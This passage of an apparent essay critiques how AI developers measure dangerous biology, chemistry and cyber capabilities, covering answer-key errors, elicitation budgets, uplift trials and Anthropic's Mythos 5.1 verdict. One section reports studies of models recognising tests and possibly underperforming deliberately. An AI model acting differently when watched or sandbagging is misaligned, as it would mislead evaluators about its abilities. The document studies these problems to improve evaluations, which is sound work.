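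The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* points out that expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. Questions also had to be ones that the models of the time failed, which probably made the problem worse, because a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong if the key is wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys, and models correctly answer 80% of the sound ones. If the organisers keep only the questions that models appear to fail, 21% of the final test will have wrong keys. Any developer that selects new questions because current models fail them risks the same problem.

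If 18% of the answers in the key are wrong and a model never matches them, it can score at most 82%, so it would fail a fixed pass mark of 85% however capable it is. A pass mark based on the scores of experts who answered the same questions is safer, because the errors in the key lower their scores too.

### What to disclose about grading

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide on a Canadian government website, says evaluators should publish enough for readers to understand and trust their results. For a grader, this should include how many successes and failures the experts found in the hand-graded sample, and how many of each the grader got right. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports these figures for GPT-5.4, which classified pairs of review comments as similar or dissimilar. It got 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs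 right. Readers can therefore calculate a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97% and check the correction themselves, which they could not do from the overall agreement of 93% alone.

Small samples also make estimates of grader agreement imprecise. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports 68% agreement between a model grader and individual experts, but with only 50 expert judgments, the 95% interval runs from 54% to 80%. Anthropic advises evaluators to check model graders against expert labels, publish the agreement, consider using a different model as the grader, and read some transcripts by hand.

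Reports should also explain how the developer counted refusals. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a refusal on a long virology task scored zero. Under that rule, a model that refuses 10% of runs and succeeds on 80% of the rest scores 72%.

For expert panels, the developer should publish each expert's rating, with names removed, as well as the average. For automatic checks and answer keys, it should report how many items it audited, whether the audit included items that models passed, how many items it removed, and the score before and after the removals. It can publish all of this without revealing any hazardous question or answer.

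## How much the score depends on the effort put into eliciting it

Even on a well-designed test with accurate grading, a score depends on the setup as well as the model. The setup includes the prompt, the harness (the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns), the budget, the number of attempts and the version of the model. Elicitation means choosing these so that the model shows its full ability. If elicitation is poor, a model that has crossed a threshold can score below the pass mark, and adding more test questions will not correct the error.

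*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 METR finding that, on certain agent tasks, elicitation affected scores much more than the model version did. The best models now need less help in some respects, but the setup can still change an evaluation's conclusion.

### Prompts and harnesses

ExploitBench measures how far a model can get towards exploiting each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and awards up to 16 flags per flaw. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 five times per flaw in each of two setups, with up to 300 turns per run. In the first, the model made a single uninterrupted attempt. In the second, the harness prompted it to keep trying if it stopped early without a full exploit. The model averaged 11.80 flags without these prompts and 12.61 with them.

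The difference is about 5% of the available flags, as large as the gap between 75% and 80% in the earlier example, which took about 530 items to detect. Anthropic set no pass mark for ExploitBench, but if one had fallen between the two scores, a prompt to keep trying would have determined whether the model passed.

Such prompts do not help every model. Lee and Brumley (2026), who introduced the test in *ExploitBench*, tried a wider set of coaching prompts on nine models. The harness told a model to continue, and also reminded it to submit its work and to consolidate its progress near the end. The table counts the flaws on which a model reached the third of five levels, or a full exploit, in at least one of three runs.

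| Model | Third level, no coaching | Third level, coaching | Full exploit, no coaching | Full exploit, coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 35 | 37 | 18 | 16 |

Mythos Preview's changes are small enough to be due to chance. Gemini's drop may be partly technical, because connection failures that ended runs early roughly tripled. But at the third level, GPT-5.5 ranks far above Gemini if every model gets the coached setup, and slightly below it if every model gets the uncoached one.

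Lee and Brumley also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. There it reached the third level on 20 flaws, at about a fifth of the cost per run, and produced its only full exploit. GPT-5.5 therefore scored 32%, 49% or 54% at the third level, depending on the setup. The Wilson interval around the lowest score runs from 20% to 47%, which excludes the other two. With a pass mark of 40%, the model would have failed in one setup and passed in two. No setup brought it close to Mythos Preview's 18 full exploits. Elicitation, like sampling error, matters most when a model scores near the pass mark.

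Some harnesses score worse because they are slower. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) examined Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, and found that more than half of failed runs had timed out. The share was 68% with one company's harness and 18% with another's. Most of the difference in scores between harnesses disappeared when the researchers allowed more time.

Even a routine software change can matter. When Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, two of its models swapped places.

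### Budgets of tokens and time

Models read and write text in small units called tokens, and evaluators usually limit how many a model can use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how raising that limit affects scores. They work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The table shows average gains across six models.

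| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two programming tests are only weak evidence that the token budget doesn't matter there, because the larger budget was less than double the usual one. HealthBench is a clearer case of extra tokens hardly helping, since a budget 625 times as large added almost nothing. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models.

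Models score much higher on cyber tests when they have larger token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models on a set of 71 hacking exercises, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimates models' time horizons on such exercises, meaning the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the horizon is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The upward trend in horizons across the past year's models is also about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

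A low token limit reduces scores most on long tasks, because the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a person would need. One of AISI's practice networks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A low limit therefore hides a model's ability to carry out whole operations, which is the ability the cyber thresholds describe.

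Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to set a low limit. AISI explains that without its limit of 2.5 million tokens, models succeed so often on its short cyber tasks that it cannot calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps a nearly saturated test useful for comparing models, but a score obtained with it cannot show that a model is below a threshold. Limits similar to the time people had, such as the two hours of tool use on Anthropic's RNA design task, have the same drawback.

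AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. It gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling:

| Budget (million tokens) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
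|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 5% | 10% | 16% | 21% | 27% | 32% |

If the pass mark is 20%, the model reaches it at about 14 million tokens per item. A developer that tested 100 items with 2 million tokens each would measure about 5%, with a Wilson interval of 2% to 11%, and would wrongly conclude that the model was safely below the mark.

A larger token budget can raise a model's score, but it does not help a model that misunderstands the task. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens to build a cheaper system that could do a large job in their place. Removing the limit more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one task. But another agent treated a job with millions of entries as if it had only 49, answered those, and stopped with almost all of its budget unused.

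### Attempts and feedback

A developer can spend the same total budget on one long attempt or on several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt with ten, counting the ten as a success if any one succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average score rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten attempts, presumably because each attempt was too short.

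Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds is realistic only if the user can tell which attempt succeeded. An attacker can often see whether an exploit works, but someone with ten laboratory plans may have no quick way to find the sound one. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit repeated answers added 25 points when they received feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9 without it. Even the 9-point gain depends on giving credit if any submitted answer is correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the tests.

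For tasks without an easy check, the developer should therefore score the answer the model presents as final. The developer can also report the any-success score as an estimate of what a user with expert judgement could get.

### Refusals and the version tested

*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* notes that ordinary models often refuse questions in dangerous capability evaluations. A refusal lowers the score without showing that the model lacks the ability, so developers often test a helpful-only model, which they train to comply with every request. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 for its expert red teaming and its automated CB-1 tests, where refusals would have lowered the scores. It ran the automated CB-2 tests on the final model.

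A helpful-only model can have its own faults. Anthropic's still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. The company also suspected that some weaknesses its experts reported were worse in this version than in the final model, which modestly reduced its confidence in the assessment. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) points out that developers may train a model to refuse at the same time as they train its other behaviors. They would then have to make a version without refusals for testing, and its abilities might not exactly match the released model's.

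Refusals are a problem again when testing the final model, and they can depend on wording. Scale Labs found that rewording requests for help with defensive security work cut the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. If the model succeeded on every request it no longer refused, its score would rise by about 8 points with no change in ability. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends publishing results both with and without safeguards. The developer needs the score without safeguards to judge whether the model has reached a capability threshold, while the score with safeguards is closer to what an ordinary user would get.

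### Fine-tuning and worked examples

Someone who steals a model's files, or downloads an openly released model, can train it further. To estimate what they could do with it, the developer has to fine-tune the model on tasks similar to those in the test before testing it. If the tasks are too similar, the score can overstate the model's ability. METR found that Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than earlier Claude models on a test of speeding up the training of a small language model. METR thought Anthropic might have optimised the model's training for tasks of this kind, but did not measure how much that would have contributed to the result. A developer can reduce the problem by fine-tuning on one family of tasks and testing on another.

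Showing the model earlier attempts is a lower-effort alternative. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when it was given eight scored reports from an older model's attempts at RNA design, though it also had twice as many tokens and twelve times as much tool time.

### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from both and measured how often each model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The rates ranged from 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. They also depended on elicitation, because questions that worked well on one model could do little better than guessing on another.

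The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being in a test, and another in which this awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. It also cites a finding that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. Test awareness may therefore affect dangerous capability scores mainly through refusals, which using a helpful-only model should reduce.

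Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to rule out that it behaves differently because it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that training models on information about tests may make them behave more safely without mentioning a test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. If a model deliberately underperformed, a low score would be weaker evidence that it lacked the ability, though Anthropic found no real sign of deliberate underperformance in 800 transcripts from its tests of Mythos 5.1.

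### Reporting the effect of the setup

Developers should publish a curve of score against budget, along with the harness, the number of attempts, the feedback and the version of the model. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the score is only a lower limit on ability. McFadyen and colleagues estimate the remaining growth from the last doubling:

growth per tenfold increase = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀(2)

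Growth counts as weak if the score rises by less than one point per tenfold increase in budget. In the AISI example, the score rises by 5.4 points in the last doubling, which is 5.4/log₁₀(2), or about 18 points per tenfold increase. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which a model stops solving harder tasks. Even a flat curve applies only to the harness that produced it, since a better harness might raise the score.

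Ordinary confidence intervals treat the setup as fixed. To include it, a developer can test several reasonable setups and estimate S, the variance between their true scores. With N items, R runs of each, and the between-item and within-item variances B and W from earlier, the standard error for one setup chosen at random is roughly

√(S + (B + W/R)/N)

With 530 items and a true score of 75%, sampling alone gives a standard error of 1.9 points. If scores also vary between elicitation setups with a standard deviation of 5 points, the total standard error becomes √(5² + 1.9²), or about 5.3 points, and the 95% interval widens from about ±4 to about ±10 points. Adding items would reduce only the sampling error.

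An attacker would choose the best setup, so the developer should also report the highest score. But the highest of several scores is partly luck. Suppose five setups all have a true score of 57%, and the developer tries each on a different set of 100 items. The best result will average about 63%, enough to pass a threshold of 60%. The developer can avoid this by choosing the setup on some items and measuring its score on others. Li and colleagues did this when they chose questions for each model.

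People will also find better ways to use a model after its release. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a programming test with little elicitation and 62.2% with much more. The best current models may gain less from a better harness, but they often gain more from a larger budget. A developer could retest its older models with today's setups and use the largest gain since release as a margin. With a 14-point margin and an 80% pass mark, the developer would call a new model below the mark only if the whole interval around its score was under 66%. Like the sixfold buffer that Anthropic dropped, this margin would be uncertain, but outsiders could check it against later results.

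### Which attacker the setup should represent

Generous elicitation may overstate what real attackers could do with a model. Few criminals have a helpful-only model, a harness built by specialists and a program that marks every answer. CB-1 concerns people with basic technical training, and Anthropic says that even expert researchers with long experience of language models find it hard to get as much scientific help from them as the models can give. A skilled evaluation team's high score may therefore be weak evidence of what a novice could do.

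The large token budgets are more realistic. In AISI's tests, a run with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. If 5% of $10 runs succeed, each success costs about $200. Lee and Brumley's runs with Mythos Preview were more expensive, at about $204 each without coaching and $299 with it, but many criminal groups could still afford them. Some good harnesses are also easy to get. Codex, which anyone can download, gave GPT-5.5 most of the gain that coaching did.

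One company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), says that the resources spent on elicitation should reflect those available to the attackers in each threat scenario. The reviewers wanted the company to state what resources it assumes those attackers have. Without that detail, an outsider cannot tell whether a low score is reassuring.

The right setup also depends on what the developer wants to claim. If a model fails even with generous elicitation, weaker attackers are unlikely to succeed with it, so the result supports the claim that it is below the threshold. If it passes only with generous elicitation, the developer needs a more realistic test before concluding that it has crossed a threshold defined in terms of novices. A developer that can test only one setup before releasing a model with weaker safeguards should use the generous one,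 because a false negative could cause much more harm than a false positive.

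## Comparing the model with people: uplift trials and expert baselines

A skilled evaluation team's score shows what a model can do, but CB-1 and OpenAI's High level in biology depend on how much the model helps someone else. To judge whether a model "significantly helps" someone, evaluators need to compare what that kind of person can do with and without it. This difference is called uplift, and the most direct way to measure it is a trial in which some people have the model and others do not. The Frontier Model Forum points out that such a trial also avoids assuming that the lack of one particular skill is what stops an attacker.

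In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). But models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so a model's own score is a poor substitute for an uplift trial.

### What a sound trial needs

A sound trial randomly assigns people to a group that uses the model or a control group that doesn't. If participants could choose, people who are better at using AI might choose the model group, and the developer could mistake their skill for the model's help. The control group should have internet access, because Anthropic and others want to know what the model adds beyond the most accessible alternative. Graders should not know which group produced the work, since an expert who expects the model to help may mark its users more generously.

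The developer also has to choose the main outcome in advance, because if a trial measures many outcomes, one may well look statistically significant by chance.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Amazon that followed most of these rules. For chemistry and biology, participants had to have taken at least one college course in the subject but not completed a degree in it. One group planned an attack without the model and revised the plan with it the next day. A second group planned without the model, and a third had it from the start. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

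Comparing the third group's plans with the other two groups' first-day plans shows how much the model helps with a new plan. The first group's overnight improvement is harder to interpret, because some of it could come from having a second day, and no group revised its plans without the model.

Gupta and colleagues found that plans made with the model sometimes contained expert-quality instructions, but they confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Expert-quality text therefore doesn't establish uplift. Their rule counts uplift as material only if it is both large and statistically significant, so a small trial would rarely confirm uplift. Developers using such a rule need to publish the confidence interval along with the conclusion.

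### The Claude Opus 4 trial

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
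|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and applied stricter safeguards. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure.

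Anthropic does not define the ± in these scores. Suppose it is the standard deviation of the participants' scores, and each group had nine people. Each average then has a standard error of 13/√9, or 4.3 points, which is 6.9% of the Opus 4 score and 17.3% of the control score. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is roughly

√(0.069² + 0.173²) = 0.186

Multiplying and dividing 2.53 by e^(1.96 × 0.186) gives a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 3.6. If the ± is instead a 95% interval around each average, the ratio's interval is about 1.4 to 4.4. The ± is unlikely to be a standard error, because that would require nearly everyone in the control group to have scored close to 0% or 100%.

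Both plausible intervals include 2.8, so Anthropic was right that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, because its score is low and a small change in it has a large effect on the ratio. If the control group had averaged 22.5%, the ratio would have reached 2.8 with no change in Opus 4's score.

No model could have reached the upper mark of 5, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic offered "raw uplift" of at least 0.8 as an alternative, but if that means the difference between the two scores, it was also impossible, since the difference could be at most 0.75.

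### Later trials of written plans

Anthropic's later trials mostly recruited biologists with PhDs. In one series, they wrote protocols for recovering a difficult virus, and graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each one contained. The table uses figures from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | People with the model | Days allowed | Average critical failures | Mark for concern at the time |
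|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 | Below 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 | Below 1.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 | Below 1.8 |

People using Opus 4.6 did worse than people using the older Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.6 scored higher on several automated biology tests. The shorter deadline and chance differences between two groups of ten may each explain some of this. A trial of this size cannot reliably rank two models of similar ability.

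For the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic had also registered in advance that an uplift ratio above 2 would be an important signal. The result was 1.97. The average score with the model was 66.8%, which implies a control score of about 33.9%. If the control group had scored half a percentage point lower, the ratio would have reached 2. Three months later, in the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic gave the Opus 4.5 model-assisted average as 61%, a change more than ten times that margin.

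In the same card, Anthropic lowered the mark for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8, after experts advised that 1.8 better reflected the difficulty of real laboratory work. This was reasonable, because a single critical failure would probably ruin the protocol. But the change determined the next result, since Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures and would have met the old mark.

Anthropic also tested whether models help with more original work. Twenty molecular biologists spent up to 20 hours on reports about new biological workflows, and those with a model scored about twice as high as those without. Experts did not broadly judge any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. In a later trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to construct catastrophic scenarios. Anthropic describes no control group, so the trial measured the quality of the plans but not how much the model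 improved them. For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared teams of generalists with teams of specialists, which is closer to the CB-2 criterion.

Few other developers have published such trials. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed a trial only for Anthropic, although OpenAI had published one in January 2024. OpenAI's trial tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of their answers on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither increase was statistically significant.

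The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent trial, which compared the help that novices got from Beam, a new model, with the help they got from Kimi K3. It found no statistically significant difference. The report concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the trial's small sample, which included a significant outlier, is weak evidence for that. A comparison between two models also can't show how much either one helps novices beyond what they could do with the internet alone.

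### The Active Site laboratory trial

All of these trials assessed written work. The research organisation Active Site and its partners ran a much larger trial from June to August 2025 to find out whether models help novices do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus and received no technical instruction. The 77 people in the model group could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 could use the internet with AI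 tools blocked.

An independent statistician assigned the groups at random. Two couriers collected and mixed the samples so that the staff who assessed them did not know which group each came from. The researchers could not hide the group assignments from participants, so people without the models might have given up more easily. However, both groups reported similar effort and frustration.

The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with the models did so (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it, but it counts against a tripling. If two more people in the model group had completed all three tasks, the ratio would have been 1.18.

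The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

Other outcomes were more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

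The trial also shows why beating the average expert on the Virology Capabilities Test is weak evidence that a model has crossed CB-1. According to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The trial's participants had o3, but it did not clearly help them finish the work.

A determined attacker might do better than these novices. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, so its results are not an upper limit on what current models can do. On the other hand, the trial gave participants a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

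### Telling a twofold uplift from a threefold one

Suppose a model doubles people's results, and a developer wants to show that it does not triple them. With a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm has to be

ln(3/2)/(1.96 + 0.84) = 0.145

If the outcome is the share of people who finish, with n people in each group, the square of that standard error is roughly

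[(1 − p₁)/p₁ + (1 − p₀)/p₀]/n

where p₁ is the success rate with the model and p₀ the rate without it. With Active Site's control rate of 6.6%, a doubling gives 13.2%, and the developer needs about 990 people per group. For average scores, each (1 − p)/p becomes the square of the standard deviation divided by the average.

| Outcome | Without the model | With the model | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
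| Share who finish | 6.6% | 13.2% | 990 |
| Share who finish | 20% | 40% | 263 |
| Average score, standard deviation 20 points | 25% | 50% | 39 |
| Average score, standard deviation 13 points | 25% | 50% | 17 |

Trials that grade plans need far fewer people, which is a good reason to use them, but they measure the quality of a plan rather than whether anyone could carry it out. Smaller differences still take many people to detect. If Opus 4's true ratio was 2.53, Anthropic would have needed about 240 people per group to show that it was below 2.8.

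The developer also has to decide which ratio counts as significant help. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a hypothetical repeat of the Active Site trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Such a forecast is uncertain, but it links the ratio to the harm that the threshold is meant to prevent.

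### How reliable the expert baselines are

Many automated tests use experts' scores as the pass mark for the model. Some of these baselines are based on very little human data. For SecureBio's creative biology questions, the company's own researchers first expected experts to score about 10%. Biologists with PhDs later took some of the questions and scored 14%. On a bioinformatics test, experts also completed only some of the tasks, scoring 62.3%. Anthropic sensibly compared this with Opus 4.5's 73.2% on the same tasks, since the remaining ones might have been easier or harder.

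Suppose nine experts average 60% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the developer uses that average as the pass mark. The mark has a standard error of 15/√9, or 5 points. If a model's true score is near 60%, its measured score on 530 items has a standard error of 2.1 points. The difference between the measured score and the mark then has a standard error of √(5² + 2.1²), or 5.4 points, so the model has to score nearly 11 points above or below the mark before the difference is significant. Reducing the mark's standard error to 2 points would take about 56 experts.

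Percentiles are uncertain too. Anthropic's first mark on Dyno's RNA design task is the 75th percentile of scores from 57 people. That is an unusually large sample, but the 75th percentile of the wider population they represent could still be anywhere from about the 36th to the 50th of those scores, counting up from the lowest. The second mark, the best score, has a different weakness, because testing more people can only raise it.

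Recruitment and pay affect how hard people try. Dyno's participants appear to have been job candidates, who had a strong reason to do well but were told to spend no more than two to three hours. Active Site paid its novices by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. For the Opus 4 trial, Anthropic hired people through the contractor suppliers SepalAI and Mercor. People who earn the same whatever they score may give up on the hardest parts. This lowers the pass mark in an expert baseline and raises the apparent uplift in a control group, so both errors tend to produce false positives.

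Unequal resources can produce the opposite error. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources on the RNA task, based on their wages and the price of the model's tokens. If so, the model might have scored higher with an equal budget. Readers could judge these biases better if developers published how many people set each baseline, how they were recruited and paid, and how much time they had.

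### Trials take longer than models last

Four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial, according to METR. Participants received GPT-5 about six weeks in and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week, so the trial measured the effect of a changing set of models. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the final session. The project cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Even Anthropic's much shorter trials of Mythos Preview used an earlier version of the model, and the company used automated tests to argue that the two versions had comparable abilities.

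METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, independently of release dates, and using them to check what the results of faster automated tests mean. If a trial included several models, researchers could see whether those with higher test scores also gave people more uplift. Measuring each model's uplift would require a larger trial, because each model would need its own group of participants, although METR says adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place.

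A finding of high uplift should usually remain useful when a stronger model arrives, because the new model will probably help at least as much, but a finding of low uplift becomes outdated much sooner. METR therefore limits its proposal to models whose developers can still tighten the safeguards after release. Once a developer has published a model's files for anyone to download, it can't tighten the safeguards on those copies if a later trial finds dangerous uplift.

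## Biology and chemistry: checking the verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, it treated the model as having CB-1 abilities (significant help with known biological and chemical weapons) but judged that the model lacked CB-2 abilities (replacing the rare experts needed for novel ones). Test scores give some support to the CB-1 conclusion. The model passed both automated tests for CB-2, so the CB-2 conclusion rests instead on weaknesses that experts described after working with the model.

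The table lists the main evidence in Anthropic's system card.

| Evidence | Threshold | Result for Mythos 5.1 | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two virology planning tasks | CB-1 | 0.81 and 0.87 | Pass mark: above 0.80 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | CB-1 | 0.58 | Pass mark: 0.221 |
| DNA-screening test | CB-1 | Met every criterion for 1 of 10 pathogens | Low-concern mark: 10 of 10 |
| RNA design, eight runs | CB-2 | Passed the first mark | 75th percentile of 57 people |
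| AAV prediction, eight runs per condition | CB-2 | Passed | A standard protein-prediction model |
| Tabletop exercise, five teams | Both | Graders could not reliably tell specialists' work from generalists' | No mark |
| Expert ratings of the model's help, from 0 to 4 | Both | Biology: median of 2. Chemistry: 3, 3 and 0 | No mark, but 4 means comparable to a world-leading expert |

### Scores near the CB-1 marks

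Mythos 5.1 only just passed one of the virology planning tasks. Anthropic's text gives neither the number of runs nor an interval for these scores. Suppose it ran each task ten times and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.10. The 95% intervals would then be about 0.74 to 0.88 for one task and 0.80 to 0.94 for the other. With that much variation, Anthropic would need about 380 runs for a measured 0.81 to be significantly above 0.80.

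Two tasks are also a very small sample. If they were chosen at random from virology planning tasks, their average of 0.84 has a 95% interval from 0.46 to 1, the maximum score. Running the same two tasks more times would hardly narrow that interval.

It is not entirely clear which version of the model earned these scores. Anthropic writes in its summary of findings that it ran all the evaluations on the final version, but a few pages later it explains that several CB-1 test scores come from the earlier helpful-only version.

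Claude Mythos 5.1 clearly passed the Virology Capabilities Test, scoring more than two and a half times the pass mark. But the test does not rank recent models reliably. Anthropic had just updated its software for the test to support newer models' reasoning settings, and the update reversed the order of two of those models.

| Model | Older version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
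| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not reported | 0.58 |

Opus 5 went from three points ahead of Mythos 5 to four points behind. On a test of about 300 questions with one run each, two separately measured scores would have to differ by about eight points for the gap to be statistically significant, so neither lead is. Anthropic says the changes don't meaningfully affect its view of CB-1 abilities, and that is clearly right for a mark of 0.221.

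The ranking could matter for other decisions. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5, and gave Opus 5 the lighter protections it had used for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic presumably had grounds other than this test, because Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the older version.

On the DNA-screening test, Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for only one pathogen, and only once. If the ten pathogens are a random sample, the Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 2% to 40%, far below the low-concern mark. The grading is a bigger problem than the small sample. Anthropic warns that the automatic grader may reject some valid approaches and accept designs that would not work. If it wrongly accepted 1% of failed designs, 100 failed attempts would produce at least one false success 63% of the time. Every model also got the highest possible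 result on two of the five criteria, so only the other three could separate them. Both the low score and the single success are therefore weak evidence about whether the model reaches CB-1.

Anthropic says in its executive summary that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", but in its detailed assessment it says the model "may cross" the CB-1 threshold. The second wording fits the evidence better. None of these three tests measured whether someone with a science degree gets further with the model than without it. Anthropic lists uplift trials among its methods, but the card includes no results from a trial comparing novices with and without Mythos 5.1. The difference in wording has little practical effect, because Anthropic already applied CB-1 protections to its earlier models and would have applied them to this one in either case.

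### Passing both tests for CB-2

Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 eight times on the RNA task, in which the model predicts how well unfamiliar sequences will perform and designs better ones. It beat the 75th percentile of the 57 people on both parts, and the 90th percentile on prediction. Anthropic does not report that the model's average beat the best person's score, which would have passed the second mark.

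One of the eight runs beat the best person at prediction, and Anthropic concludes that the model "matches the top US labor-market performers". That run is weak evidence for the claim, because the model had eight tries and each person presumably had one. If the model's runs were only typical of the top quarter of participants, about 14 people, the best of the eight would still beat all 14 about 36% of the time (8/22). The average of the eight runs is better evidence, but with so few runs its 95% interval extends 0.84 standard deviations each way.

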